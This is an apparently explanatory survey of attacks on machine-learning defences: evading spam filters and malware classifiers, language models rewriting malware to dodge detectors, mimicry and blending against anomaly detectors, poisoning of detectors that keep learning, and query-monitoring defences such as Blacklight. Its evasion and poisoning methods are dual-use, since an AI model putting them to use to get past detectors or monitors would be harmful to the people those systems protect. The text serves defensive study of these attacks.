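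Automation may suit this field better than most of computer security. Nasr and colleagues point out that people still find the best attacks on ordinary computer systems, whereas simple algorithms such as projected gradient descent break image defences far more effectively than any person could by hand. People's role has been to choose what the algorithm should maximise. Mislabelled images can also be counted automatically, which gives an agent clear feedback after each attempt.

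If agents learn to do that remaining part, inventors could have a defence attacked for a few dollars before they submit a paper. This would remove one of the causes that Carlini named, the shortage of people with the skill and time to test defences. Inventors would still have an incentive not to search too thoroughly for flaws in their own defences, unless conferences required the test.

### Whether the game resembles real attacks

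*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer et al., 2018) argued that few real attackers have to keep their changes invisible. Someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can cover the sign or knock it down. Someone trying to get a forbidden picture past a filter can crop it, recolour it or start with a different picture, as long as people can still see what it shows. Defences that hold only when no pixel value changes by more than 8/255 of its range do little against either attacker.

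An attacker may not need to alter images at all, and can instead submit ordinary ones until the classifier gets one wrong. Adversarial training makes this attack easier. The leading robust model on CIFAR-10 misclassifies about 6.3% of unaltered images, so an attacker would need about 16 attempts on average to find a mistake. The best ordinary model misclassifies 0.5%, which raises the average to about 200 attempts.

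Supporters of this research reply that its exact rules allowed researchers to discover that so many defences did not work. Nobody can list every change that leaves a stop sign recognisable, so researchers use a limit that anyone can check, such as changing no pixel by more than 8/255. A classifier that cannot handle tiny changes is also unlikely to resist an attacker with more freedom. The methods have also spread beyond small pixel changes. Researchers developed a method of averaging over random changes to make physical objects that fool a classifier from many angles, and others have used printed stickers to make classifiers misread road signs.

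The second of these replies justifies the game as a minimum test, but passing it is little evidence that a network can withstand other attacks. In the 20-pixel experiment, for example, networks that did well under one exact rule failed badly under another. The critics' case is weaker for filters on uploaded pictures, where an attacker may want the image to look untouched, for instance to sell a copied photograph.

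Carlini would like more papers on narrower and more realistic threat models. He writes that reviewers tend to reject them because they expect a defence to work against everything, and that the papers promising this turn out to be wrong. A company that checks photographed cheques, for example, could assume that the attacker has one or two tries and never sees the network's scores. Its defence might then be useful even if it failed a white-box test.

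## Spam filters and malware classifiers

Spammers were attacking learned classifiers for money long before researchers began altering photographs to fool image classifiers. Biggio and Roli date the first research on these attacks to 2004, when two groups showed that a few well-chosen changes to an email could fool a spam filter while leaving the message readable. Biggio and Roli call these emails the first adversarial examples against linear spam classifiers.

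### How a word-count filter scores a message

A naive Bayes filter, the most common kind at the time, counts how often each word occurs in known spam and in known legitimate mail. It then scores a new message with the sum

$$\log \frac{P(\text{spam})}{P(\text{legit})} + \sum_{i} \log \frac{P(w_i \mid \text{spam})}{P(w_i \mid \text{legit})}$$

and blocks the message if the total is above a threshold. The first term reflects how common spam is overall. Each word *w*ᵢ then adds to the score if it is more common in spam and subtracts from it if it is more common in legitimate mail. The method is "naive" because it treats every word as separate evidence, whether or not the words make sense together.

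Suppose half of all mail is spam and a filter blocks any message whose odds of being spam exceed 9 to 1. An advertisement contains three words that are 20, 50 and 3 times as common in spam as in legitimate mail. Its odds are 20 × 50 × 3 = 3,000 to 1, so the filter blocks it. The spammer then keeps the advertisement as it is but adds four words that are each five times as common in legitimate mail as in spam. Each added word divides the odds by 5, so they fall to 3,000/625, or 4.8 to 1, and the message gets through.

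The programmer Paul Graham, who popularised these filters, wrote in 2002 that spammers could not exploit this because they would need words especially common in the recipient's own mail, such as friends' names, and had no way to learn what those words were. A year later, in *So Far, So Good*, Graham (2003) reported that spammers were trying to add innocent words and that his filter still caught over 99.7% of spam.

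### Graham-Cumming's feedback attack

John Graham-Cumming, who wrote the spam filter POPFile, tested Graham's argument on it in 2004. *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (Graham-Cumming, 2006) reports that when he added random words to a short spam message, only 0.04% of the altered messages got through.

He then gave the attacker feedback. Each message linked to a remote picture, which the mail program fetched when the recipient opened the message, so the sender learned which messages had arrived. Graham-Cumming trained a second filter on the added words and these results. After 10,000 messages to one user, he had found by experiment a small set of words that would get spam past that user's filter, although Graham had been right that a spammer could not guess them.

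The attack was impractical because almost anyone would notice 10,000 messages, and mail programs could stop it by not loading remote pictures. Graham-Cumming also noticed that people who sold other kinds of filter tended to say that adding words to spam worked, while those who sold or promoted Bayesian filters said it didn't.

### Filter and spammer as players with costs

*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) models the contest between spammer and filter as a game in which both sides gain and lose points. The spammer gains 20 points for each spam message that gets through and loses one for each word added, so adding more than about 20 words isn't worthwhile. The filter gains one point for each correct decision and loses one for each spam message it misses. It loses 10, 100 or 1,000 points for blocking a legitimate message, depending on the version of the game.

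The spammer looks for the cheapest disguise. If change *i* costs *W*ᵢ and lowers the filter's score by *g*ᵢ, the problem is to minimise

$$\sum_i W_i \delta_i \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i g_i \delta_i \ge \text{gap}, \quad \delta_i \in \{0, 1\}$$

where the gap is the distance from the message's score to the threshold, and δᵢ is 1 if the spammer makes the change. When every added word costs the same, the spammer simply adds the most innocent words first.

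Dalvi's team then calculated the filter's best response. When a message looks innocent, the new filter works out which spam messages the spammer would have altered to produce it, and adds their probabilities to the chance that the message is spam. The team tested this on mail from a linguistics discussion list, with 481 spam messages and 2,412 legitimate ones. With the 10-point penalty, an ordinary filter missed 94 of the spam messages before the attack and all 481 after it. The new filter missed 93 after the attack. When the spammer replaced words with synonyms, the new filter missed 164 spam messages, compared with 408 for the ordinary filter.

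The new filter also blocked no legitimate mail in the added-words test, while the ordinary one blocked two legitimate messages. If a message looks like obvious spam but a spammer could easily have disguised it, the new filter classifies it as legitimate, because a spammer would be expected to disguise it. But a spammer could then get an advertisement through by leaving it undisguised, so the result depends on spammers always acting as predicted. Lowd and Meek, who worked on the same problem, called the assumptions unrealistic, because Dalvi's spammer knows everything about the original filter and nothing about the adjustment.

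When Dalvi's team let the spammer and the filter keep taking turns, neither settled on a fixed strategy. The spammer added the words that looked most innocent, and the retrained filter learned to associate them with spam. The spammer then dropped those words, so the next filter rated them innocent again. The filter's average score alternated between two values, much like the cycle between defences A and B in the small game with two attacks.

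### How many queries an attacker needs

Dalvi's spammer knew the filter's weights, but a real spammer has to discover them. Lowd and Meek measured how hard this is in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*. They trained a naive Bayes filter and a maximum entropy filter on 500,000 messages labelled by Hotmail users. Both filters add up word weights, but training sets the maximum entropy filter's weights to separate spam from legitimate mail as well as possible. They set both filters to block 10% of legitimate mail, a high rate they attributed partly to users' labelling mistakes.

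When an attacker had no feedback, adding random dictionary words made messages look more like spam, probably because so many spammers were already using them. Words that were common in news articles or online discussions but rare in spam worked much better.

An attacker who can see whether the filter blocks a message can start from one blocked message and one accepted message, and change words one at a time until two versions differ by a single word, with one blocked and the other accepted. The blocked version is then so close to the filter's threshold that adding one innocent word will usually get it through. The attacker tries each word in the dictionary on it and keeps the ones that work. A longer search also ranks the words by strength. The table shows how many added words it took to get half of the previously blocked spam through, with the number of test messages in brackets.

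| Attack | Naive Bayes | Maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Best word list without feedback | 112 (0) | 149 (0) |
| First innocent words found | 59 (3,083) | 20 (4,262) |
| Strongest innocent words | 29 (61,982) | 9 (68,987) |

The maximum entropy filter missed 31% less spam than naive Bayes when not under attack, but it was much easier to fool once the attacker could send test messages. It relied on a few words with very large weights, so an attacker who found them needed to add few others. Lowd and Meek retrained it with smaller weights, which forced the attacker to add 60% to 100% more words, but it was still easier to fool than naive Bayes. Reducing the weights further would have made it less accurate on ordinary mail.

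The companion paper *Adversarial Learning* (Lowd and Meek, 2005) studied filters that add up weights. It proved that if each feature records only whether a word is present, and all changes count equally, an attacker can always find a disguise that uses at most twice the minimum number of changes. The number of queries grows no faster than a fixed power of the number of features, so a larger vocabulary does not make the search infeasible. In tests with 23,000 dictionary words, the attack took a median of 119,000 queries against the maximum entropy filter and 261,000 against naive Bayes. With lists of 1,000 words, the median was between 9,000 and 25,000. More than half of the disguises used at most 17% more changes than the minimum. These figures exclude the 16% to 28% of runs in which the attacker never found a first useful word and would have had to start again with different messages.

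The number of queries worth sending depends on the size of the target. Lowd and Meek thought it reasonable to send 100,000 test messages to get 10 million advertisements past a large provider's filter, but even 10,000 might be too many for a filter that protects only 1,000 accounts. Large providers are therefore more attractive targets, although they also see more traffic in which to notice the testing. Random errors in the filter's answers would not stop the attacker, who could average them out.

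The only defence Lowd and Meek found effective was frequent retraining. Word lists obtained by querying had reduced the amount of spam the filters blocked by between 63% and 99.9%. After retraining on examples of the attack, both filters blocked almost exactly as much spam as before the attack, or slightly more. However, the attacker kept using the old word lists, so the experiment was a static evaluation. Lowd and Meek acknowledged that the defence works only if the filter's owner can retrain faster than spammers can find new words.

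### Text inside pictures

The email security company IronPort estimated that image spam, which evaded filters that count words, grew from 1% of spam in 2005 to 21% in July 2006 (*Image spam grows to 20 percent of spam*, 2006). The sending software varied the size, colours and fonts so that no two images were identical.

Fumera, Pillai and Roli (2006), in *Spam Filtering Based On The Analysis Of Text Information Embedded Into Images*, proposed extracting text from images with character recognition software and passing it to an ordinary text classifier. Virus Bulletin's *The medium or the message?* (2006) criticised this method as slow and inaccurate, and suggested ignoring the words and learning what spam images look like. *Filtering Image Spam with Near-Duplicate Detection* describes a system that used conventional filters to catch some spam images and then looked for others that closely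 resembled them. The system wrongly flagged fewer than 0.001% of legitimate images.

Biggio, Fumera and colleagues (2007), in *Evading SpamAssassin with obfuscated text images*, measured how much spammers gained by making the text in images harder for software to read. SpamAssassin, a widely used free filter, adds up points from many rules and blocks a message that scores more than 5. Its text-reading module adds 3 points if it finds a suspicious word in a picture. The researchers replaced the pictures in 1,779 real spam emails with generated ones, distorted in three ways that spammers favoured. People could still read the text in all the generated pictures.

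At full strength, two of the three distortions defeated the text-reading module every time. With the third, the module still recognised about 66% of the pictures. But the whole filter, in its best configuration, caught between 75% and 90% of the messages even when the module had failed, because its other rules checked things that a distorted picture does not affect, such as the message text and whether the sender was on a blacklist. With the original pictures, the filter caught over 80% of the spam without the module and only 6% more with it.

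In *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses*, Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) make this argument about attacks on machine learning in general. They say researchers usually test a model alone and give the attacker free access to it, although most models in use are small parts of larger systems. The SpamAssassin experiment supports their first point, but the spammers had designed only the pictures to evade the filter. A spammer who also changed the accompanying text and sent from addresses with a clean record would presumably have got more spam through.

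Redmond Channel Partner's *Image Attachments for Spam Decline* (2007) reports that IronPort put image spam at about 20% of all spam by June 2007, down from 33% two months earlier. An IronPort product manager credited better filters but said other spamming techniques had grown to make up for the decline.

### Why malware is harder to disguise

Malware writers have less freedom than spammers or people altering images, because their programs must still work and a single wrong byte can stop them from running.

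Attackers usually avoid breaking a malicious program by adding material instead of changing what is there. Biggio and Roli give the example of inserting instructions that the program never executes. Against a static detector, which reads the file without running it, these additions can raise the count of harmless-looking features, but the attacker often can't lower the count of suspicious ones without breaking the program. Against a dynamic detector, which runs the program and watches what it does, instructions that never run have no effect.

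*Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning at Test Time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2013) tested a static detector of malicious PDF files that counted certain keywords in each file. The simulated attacker could add keywords but not remove any. A few well-chosen additions were enough to get most malicious files past a linear classifier. The attack worked nearly as well when the attacker had to train a substitute classifier on a small sample of other files.

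### Changing the features and changing the file

An attack on a list of keyword counts produces only another list of counts, and the attacker still has to build a working file that has those counts. Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2020), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, call changing the list a feature-space attack and changing the real file a problem-space attack. The difference is slight for images, because the features are the pixels and almost any set of pixel values is a valid picture, but many lists of program features correspond to no working program.

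A problem-space attack has to meet four conditions. The attacker needs a practical way to make each change, the program has to behave as before, the result should look plausible to a person examining it, and the change must survive any clean-up the detector does first, such as removing unused code. Code that an attacker adds for one harmless feature also brings other features as a side effect, some of which may look suspicious, so the attacker has to judge the added code as a whole.

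Pierazzi's team built such an attack for Android apps by transplanting code from harmless apps into malicious ones. They tested it on DREBIN, a well-known linear classifier, and on a hardened version called Sec-SVM. Sec-SVM spreads the weight more evenly over the features so that an attacker has to change many of them, which is the same idea as Lowd and Meek's smaller word weights. The attack was adaptive, because the researchers used each classifier's weights to choose what to transplant. It evaded both classifiers, and producing an altered app took a few minutes on average. The hardening forced the attacker to add more features to each app but did not prevent the attack.

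Attackers who see only a detector's verdict have a harder time. In *Learning to Evade Static PE Machine Learning Malware Models via Reinforcement Learning*, Anderson, Kharkar and colleagues (2018) trained an agent to alter Windows programs using a short list of changes meant to preserve the programs' behaviour. The agent received a reward when the detector classified the altered file as harmless. It succeeded with only a minority of files, and some of the changes broke the programs. The attack was much less successful than the white-box attack on Android apps, although the agent had far less information and could make only a few changes to each file.

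### Drift and tests in time order

Malware also changes for reasons unrelated to any particular classifier. Criminals move to new targets, reuse newly published code and abandon methods that are no longer profitable. Harmless programs change too, and researchers call both kinds of change drift. In *“In vivo” spam filtering*, Fawcett complained that data mining researchers generally treated spam as a fixed classification problem, although real spam keeps changing.

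The usual way to test a classifier hides drift. Researchers split their files at random into a training set and a test set, so the classifier trains on some files that are newer than the ones it is tested on, which is impossible in real use. Suppose a detector catches 95% of malware from families it has trained on and 40% from new ones. In a random split, nearly every family appears in the training set, so the detector scores about 95%. If half of next year's malware comes from new families, the detector will catch only 67.5% of it.

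*TESSERACT* (Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues, 2019) measured the effect with about 129,000 Android apps from 2014 to 2016, a tenth of them malicious. It scored classifiers by F1, which combines the share of malware caught with the share of alarms that are correct, and is 1 for a perfect classifier. The classifier DREBIN scored 0.91 when the apps were split randomly into training and test sets, but 0.58 when it was trained on the first year's apps and tested on those from the following two.

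Nobody attacked DREBIN in the test that showed that fall, although some malware writers may have been trying to evade the detectors of their own time. An outdated classifier is easier to attack, so a robustness test on files from the training period probably also gives too favourable a result.

### Malware rewritten with language models

Language models can rewrite a program's code without changing what it does, which gives malware authors many more possible changes than a fixed list of edits would. In December 2024, researchers at the security company Palo Alto Networks reported using a model to repeatedly rewrite malicious JavaScript, for instance by renaming variables and inserting unused code. The rewriting changed their own classifier's output from malicious to harmless in 88% of cases. They then retrained the classifier on the rewritten scripts and reported that it detected about 10%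 more of the malicious scripts found in real use.

Commercial products that also watch a program's behaviour have been harder to evade. In 2025 Kyle Avery of the security company Outflank used reinforcement learning to train a small language model to write malware that Microsoft's Defender for Endpoint would not detect. The model succeeded in about 8% of attempts, after roughly three months of work and about $1,500 of computing. The general-purpose models he tried succeeded less than 1% of the time. At 8%, an attacker needs 12 or 13 attempts on average, which is practical if the attacker can test against a private copy of the product, but each failed attempt on a victim's computer would raise an alarm.

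Criminals have also experimented with programs that rewrite themselves. In November 2025 Google described PROMPTFLUX, a malicious script that requested new versions of its own code from Google's Gemini model. Google judged that the script was still in development and could not yet compromise a victim's device. Such a program has to contact a language model while it runs, which is a new sign that defenders can look for. Attackers can avoid that contact by generating the variants beforehand.

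These results come from models available in 2025 or earlier, and newer ones write much better code. The experiments also measure how well rewritten malware can evade particular detectors, and none of them measures how much of the malware in circulation was rewritten by language models.

### The cost of a variant and the cost of retraining

An attacker can produce another variant with very little effort. Adding words to an email is easy, Pierazzi's software altered an Android app in minutes, and Biggio and Roli note that automatic tools let even unskilled attackers create new versions. The defender has to collect examples of the new variant, label them correctly, retrain the classifier, check that it does not block legitimate files and send the update to every customer. The check on legitimate files is particularly important because an update that deletes part of a popular program may do more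 damage than the malware.

But the defender does not have to retrain once for every variant. One update can stop thousands of variants that share a weakness, as it did with Lowd and Meek's word lists, and the attacker then has to search for a new method. The useful comparison is between the time that search takes and the time the defender needs to respond. Suppose an attacker needs *a* days to find a new method, the defender needs *r* days to deploy a classifier that stops it, and the attacker starts searching again only when the old method fails. The attacker then has a working method for a share of the time equal to

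$$\frac{r}{a + r}$$

If the attacker's search takes two days and the defender's response takes five, the response takes up 5/7, or 71%, of the total time. Cutting the response to one day reduces its share to 33%. If language models also cut the search to half a day, the share rises to 67%.

A mail provider can retrain a filter on its own servers and protect all its users at once, so *r* can be very small. A detector installed on customers' machines takes longer to update. The defender can also increase *a* by giving attackers less feedback, or by using features that are hard for attackers to change, such as a program's behaviour or a sender's record. In the SpamAssassin test, such rules kept working after distorted pictures had defeated the module that read the pictures.

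## Anomaly detectors for networks and query streams

Spam filters and malware classifiers learn from examples of attacks, so they work best on attacks that resemble earlier ones. A zero-day attack exploits a flaw that defenders don't know about, so there are no earlier examples to learn from. Defenders cannot write a signature for the exploit until they discover it, which may take months. An anomaly detector learns what normal activity looks like, without examples of attacks, and raises an alarm at departures from it, so it might detect a zero-day attack.

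*Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (Kloft and Laskov, 2012) studies one of the simplest designs. The detector turns each request to a web server into a list of numbers, for instance by counting how often each sequence of three bytes occurs, and treats the list as a point in space. It takes the average of the training points as the centre of normal traffic and raises an alarm at any request farther from the centre than a fixed radius *r*.

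Kloft and Laskov trained the detector on 1,000 ordinary requests to a research institute's web server and tested it on attacks drawn from 20 real exploits in a public toolkit for security testing. The training data contained no attacks, so every exploit was new to the detector, as a zero-day would be. They had adjusted the exploits to resemble the ordinary requests in some respects, for instance by using the address of a real web server, but had not designed them to evade the detector. Averaged over all settings with a false-alarm rate of up to 1%, the detector caught about 99% of the attacks when it counted three-byte sequences and 91% when it counted single bytes.

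### Why most alarms are false

A low false-alarm rate can still produce far more false alarms than true ones, because attacks are so rare. Suppose a network produces a million events a day, ten of them malicious. The detector catches 99% of the malicious events and raises a false alarm for 0.1% of the harmless ones. It then raises about ten true alarms and 1,000 false ones a day. The share of alarms that are real is

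$$\frac{10 \times 0.99}{10 \times 0.99 + 999{,}990 \times 0.001} \approx 0.0098$$

or about 1%. Analysts who spent five minutes on each alarm would need 84 hours to check one day's alarms.

Catching every malicious event instead of 99% would barely help, because the analysts would get only one more true alarm every ten days. For half of the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.001%, or one harmless event in 100,000. The same arithmetic applies to filters that look for malicious instructions in text meant for language models.

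The number of false alarms depends on the amount of traffic. The institute's server received about 14,500 requests a day, so a false-alarm rate of 0.1% would mean about 15 false alarms a day, which one person could check. A website with 100 million requests a day would have 100,000 at the same rate. An attacker can also cause more false alarms by sending junk until the operator switches the detector off.

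### Why network operators rarely used them

In *Outside the Closed World* (2010), Sommer and Paxson asked why operators had deployed so few anomaly detectors after years of research. One reason they gave was the harm that errors do. An online shop loses little if it recommends the wrong book, but in network security every false alarm takes up an analyst's time and a missed intrusion may do serious damage. They also argued that machine learning is better at recognising things similar to its training examples than at judging things it has never encountered.

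That judgement is especially hard for network traffic, which varies so much between sites and from hour to hour that harmless traffic is often unusual. An alarm shows only that an event was unusual, so the analyst still has to work out whether it was an attack. Researchers also had little realistic data for testing their detectors, because organisations are reluctant to share traffic that contains private information.

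Lecture slides from Stanford University, which cite Sommer and Paxson, list several remedies. An operator can limit the detector to a narrower task, combine measurements over a suitable period, process the alarms before anyone looks at them, and give analysts extra information to help them check each alarm faster. Another remedy is to use machine learning only to find which features matter, and then build a conventional detector from them.

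Combining events can help a great deal. Suppose the million daily events come from 10,000 machines, with 100 events each, and analysts look only at machines with at least three alarms in a day. If false alarms are independent, only one or two healthy machines a day will reach three. An intruder who carries out all ten malicious actions on one machine will almost certainly trigger at least three alarms. In practice, more healthy machines would reach three, because false alarms come in clusters, for example when somebody installs a new program. An intruder could also stay below the limit by spreading the ten actions over several machines or days.

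### Mimicry and blending

An intruder who knows which behaviour a detector classifies as normal can try to imitate that behaviour. Wagner and Soto showed how this works against detectors that monitor programs on a single computer in their 2002 paper *Mimicry Attacks on Host-Based Intrusion Detection Systems*. Many of these detectors recorded system calls, which are the requests a program makes to the operating system, for instance to open a file. They raised an alarm if a program made a short sequence of calls that had never occurred in normal use.

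Suppose the detector checks three consecutive calls at a time, and the program normally makes the calls A B C A B D A B C. The intruder has taken over the program just after a call B and needs to make call C and then call D. Making them one after the other produces the sequence B C D, which is new, so the detector raises an alarm. But the intruder can instead make the calls C A B D, which produce only the normal sequences B C A, C A B and A B D. The extra calls A and B don't interfere with the attack if the intruder chooses versions of them that have no effect.

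Wagner and Soto developed a theoretical framework for judging how well a detector resists mimicry attacks, broke one published detector and worked through an attack on a real implementation. Defenders responded by recording more about each system call, such as its arguments (the name of the file to be opened, for example) or the place in the program that made it. Researchers then found mimicry attacks against a detector that also checked where calls were made, and suggested randomising parts of the program to make the attacks harder.

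Attackers had learned to evade signature-based network defences with polymorphic techniques, which rewrite each copy of an exploit so that the copies share no fixed pattern. *Polymorphic Blending Attacks* (Fogla, Sharif and colleagues, 2006) points out that the copies still did not look like normal traffic, so anomaly detectors still gave good protection. The paper's blending attack removed that protection by matching the statistics of each copy to those of normal traffic.

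Blending has been tested on PAYL, a detector that compares how often each byte value occurs in a packet with its frequency in normal traffic. The attacker watches normal traffic, builds a similar profile, and encodes and pads the exploit until its byte frequencies match the profile. Padding makes the packet longer. If one byte value occurs 40 times in the encoded exploit but makes up only 4% of normal traffic, the packet has to be at least 40/0.04 = 1,000 bytes long. If the exploit doesn't fit into a normal-sized packet, the attacker has to encode it differently or split it up.

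Detectors can make blending harder by counting longer sequences of bytes. Fogla and Lee, who had both worked on the blending attack, proved that matching such a profile exactly is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case quickly. But Kloft and Laskov note that approximate matches are good enough in practice, at least when the sequences are short. A later detector, Anagram, also added randomness to its model. The random choices act as a key in Kerckhoffs's sense, so an attacker who knows a site's normal traffic still does not know exactly what the detector checks.

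### Poisoning a detector that keeps learning

Normal activity changes as websites add pages and users install new programs. A detector that was never retrained would raise more and more false alarms, so many detectors keep learning while in use. Nobody checks the new data by hand, so an attacker can send requests that each look normal but gradually change what the detector accepts.

Kloft and Laskov calculated how many such requests an attacker needs. In their model, the detector updates its centre after every request it accepts, ignores those it rejects, and keeps its radius fixed. Following Kerckhoffs, they assume that the attacker knows the algorithm and the centre's current position. They consider this realistic because an attacker who can observe traffic to the same server can collect roughly the data the detector was trained on.

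The attacker has an exploit that lies outside the radius and wants the detector to accept it. The most effective request lies on the boundary in the direction of the exploit, because no other accepted request moves the average as far towards the exploit. After each update, the attacker sends another request on the new boundary, until the exploit lies inside it.

Suppose first that the detector starts with *n* points and forgets nothing. Adding one point at distance *r* moves the average by *r*/(*n* + 1). The next boundary point moves it by *r*/(*n* + 2), because the average now covers one more point. After *i* attack points the centre has moved by *D* radii, where

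$$D = \sum_{k=1}^{i} \frac{1}{n+k} \le \ln\left(1 + \frac{i}{n}\right)$$

Solving for *i* gives the number of points the attacker needs:

$$i \ge n\,(e^{D} - 1)$$

With 1,000 starting points, moving the centre by 3*r* takes at least 1,000 × (20.086 − 1), or about 19,086 points. The logarithm slightly overstates the movement, so adding up the fractions one by one gives about ten points more.

Now suppose the detector forgets old data so that the centre always represents the last *n* points or so. In the simplest version, each new point replaces one *n*th of the current average. Every boundary point then moves the centre by *r*/*n*, however many the attacker has already sent, so that

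$$D = \frac{i}{n}$$

and moving the centre by 3*r* takes 3 × 1,000 = 3,000 points. Kloft and Laskov prove both results. They find the same rate on average if the detector discards a random old point, and a similar one if it discards the oldest. The table gives the number of attack points for other distances, again with *n* = 1,000.

| Distance the centre has to move | Nothing forgotten | Old data forgotten |
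|---|---|---|
| 0.18*r* | 197 | 180 |
| *r* | 1,718 | 1,000 |
| 3*r* | 19,086 | 3,000 |
| 5*r* | 147,413 | 5,000 |

The 20 real exploits lay only 0.06 to 0.18 radii outside the detector's boundary. At those distances, a detector that retains all past data adds less than 10% to the attacker's work compared with one that discards old data. The advantage seems much larger when the exploit is far from normal traffic.

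A detector that remembers every request also adapts more slowly as requests accumulate, which defeats the purpose of continued learning. If the average of ordinary traffic shifts after 1,000 requests, the centre moves halfway to the new average after another 1,000. If the same shift happens after a million requests, this takes another million. The centre of a detector that forgets moves halfway after about 0.69*n* requests, whenever the shift happens, as long as the new requests still fall within the radius.

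The operator can slow the attacker by choosing a larger *n*. Raising it from 1,000 to 10,000 increases the attack points needed for a move of 3*r* from 3,000 to 30,000. But the detector then needs about 6,900 ordinary requests instead of 690 to adjust halfway to a legitimate change in traffic, and it raises more false alarms in the meantime. Because the update rule treats both kinds of request the same way, adapting faster to legitimate changes also lets an attacker move the detector faster.

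Kloft and Laskov tested a detector that discards the stored point most similar to each new one. This keeps the stored points more varied, which might make them harder to distort. In simulations, the centre still moved in proportion to the number of attack points. It moved faster as the number of independent measurements increased, and with many measurements it moved faster than under the simple rule. In a test on real web traffic with 250 stored requests, the attacker had to replace only 2% to 35% of them (about 5 to 88) before the detector accepted an exploit.

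### Limiting what the attacker can move

These figures assume that the attacker sends all of the traffic. In practice, ordinary requests keep arriving and pull the centre back. Let ν be the attacker's share of the traffic. On average, each request moves the centre forward by ν/*n* radii because of the attack points and back by (1 − ν)*D*/*n* because of the ordinary ones. The pull grows with the distance *D* that the centre has already moved, so the two effects eventually balance at

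$$D = \frac{\nu}{1-\nu}$$

An attacker who sends 5% of the traffic can move the centre by about 0.05 radii on average, however long the attack lasts. Moving it by 3 radii takes 75% of the traffic. This limit protects the detector much better than a long memory does, because a longer attack moves the centre no further once the two effects balance.

The exploits were so close to the boundary, though, that the attacker would have needed only 5.5% to 15.2% of the traffic. The formula also means that the attacker has to send *D* times as many requests as all the ordinary users together. For the research institute, that is about 840 to 2,600 requests a day, which anyone could send. For a site with 100 million requests a day, it is 6 to 18 million, which would be expensive and conspicuous. The protection is therefore weakest for small sites, which are also less likely to have staff watching the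 traffic.

If the centre moves far enough, the detector starts to reject ordinary requests on the side it has moved away from. Those requests no longer pull it back, so the attack speeds up. Kloft and Laskov suggest watching for this and switching off learning if the false-alarm rate passes a threshold. In their tests, a threshold of 0.5% did not disrupt normal operation. They then simulated attacks with the easiest and the hardest of the 20 exploits:

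| Exploit | Predicted share of traffic needed | Attack failed at | Attack succeeded at |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closest to normal traffic | 5.5% | 4.5% | 6% |
| Farthest from normal traffic | 15.2% | 14% | 16% |

The predictions were accurate, but the defence depends on a reliable count of false alarms. Kloft and Laskov propose storing new data for a day or so, measuring the false-alarm rate on it, and letting the detector learn from it only if the rate is below a threshold. An attacker might also cause false alarms on purpose to keep learning switched off, which would leave the detector outdated.

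Defenders can also clean the data first. One method trains many small models on different parts of the data and discards anything that some of them flag as abnormal. This can remove attacks that got into the data by accident, but Kloft and Laskov point out that an attacker who knows the small models can still send requests that all of them accept.

ANTIDOTE, which Rubinstein and colleagues published in 2009, makes the learning method itself less sensitive to unusual data. The team studied a detector for backbone networks, which carry traffic between cities. The detector measures the traffic on every link, learns the main ways in which the measurements vary together, and raises an alarm when a change does not fit these patterns. An attacker who plans to flood one route can first add varying amounts of extra traffic to it, so that the detector learns to treat large changes there as normal.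 If the attacker starts small and increases the amount over several weeks, each week's data looks much like the previous week's.

The original detector looks for the directions with the greatest variance, which a few extreme values can change considerably. ANTIDOTE replaces variance with a measure of spread based on medians. For example, nine readings of about 10 and one of 100 have a mean of about 19 but a median of about 10. Rubinstein's team found that poisoning greatly distorted the original detector and had little effect on the robust one. However, an attacker who controls half of the readings can move the median as far as they like, and a legitimate change has little effect on it until about half of the readings change. Medians handle a small share of bad data much better than averages do, but ANTIDOTE still faces the conflict between adapting to users and resisting attackers.

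### Watching the queries sent to a model

Anomaly detection can also protect a classifier that strangers can query over the internet. An attacker who receives only the final label usually needs hundreds or thousands of queries to produce an adversarial example, and most of them are slight variations on earlier ones. A single query may look harmless, but a long series of nearly identical images is unusual. The ten broken detectors of adversarial images examined each image separately, so they could not detect such a series.

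A stateful defence remembers earlier queries. The first one for this purpose compared only queries from the same account, so an attacker could avoid it by opening several accounts. Blacklight, published in 2022, compares queries from all users. It rounds each image's pixel values and stores hashes, short codes calculated from the result, so that nearly identical images produce matching codes. It rejects any query that is too similar to an earlier one.

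An attacker can learn from the rejections which queries were too similar. OARS, which Feng and colleagues published in 2023, uses this signal to adjust existing attacks until their queries differ just enough for Blacklight to accept them. The method resembles Lowd and Meek's test messages, which a spammer could use to find a filter's threshold.

Tsingenopoulos, Rimmer and colleagues (2023), in *The Adaptive Arms Race*, argue that defenders gain little by replacing one fixed rule with another, because an attacker can learn by trial and error how to beat the new one too. They also argue that a classifier that answers every query truthfully cannot stop this kind of attack, even after adversarial training. To stop it, the classifier has to remember earlier queries and sometimes change its answer because of them.

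They built a game in which both sides use reinforcement learning, a method that adjusts behaviour to increase a reward. The attacker starts with an image that already has the desired wrong label and moves it towards the original picture without losing that label. A learning program adjusts the attack's settings, such as the size of each step. If the defence is still too strong, the program can also transform the image, for example by rotating or shifting it, so that successive queries look less alike. These changes sometimes alter the classifier's answer, so the attacker has to balance avoiding detection against getting closer to the original picture.

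The defender passes each query through a separate network, trained to give similar results for images that differ only in noise or small shifts. It then measures how far the query is from the last one it judged to be part of an attack. If the distance is below a set radius, the defender treats the query as part of the attack too. It returns the second most likely label instead of rejecting the query, so the attacker doesn't get the clear signal that OARS relies on. The defender's learning program chooses a new radius for each query. The program has no information about accounts or internet addresses, and on average half of the queries come from ordinary users.

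The team tested two existing attacks on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, allowing each attack up to 5,000 queries. BAGS tries random changes and keeps those that help. HSJA finds the boundary between two labels, estimates its direction from many nearby queries, then jumps closer to the original picture. The table shows the attack success rate, which is the share of 100 test cases in which the attacker came within a total distance of 3 of the original picture.

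| Attack | Defence | BAGS | HSJA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard settings | None | 5% | 100% |
| Learning | None | 100% | 100% |
| Standard settings | Fixed radius | 0% | 7% |
| Learning | Fixed radius | 93% | 85% |
| Learning | Trained, then frozen | 30% | 2% |
| Trained, then frozen | Learning | 0% | 0% |
| Learning | Learning, best case for the attacker | 5% | 23% |
| Learning | Learning, best case for the defender | 0% | 1% |
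| Standard settings | Blacklight | 0% | 15% |
| OARS | Blacklight | 1% | 50% |
| Learning | Blacklight | 98% | 78% |

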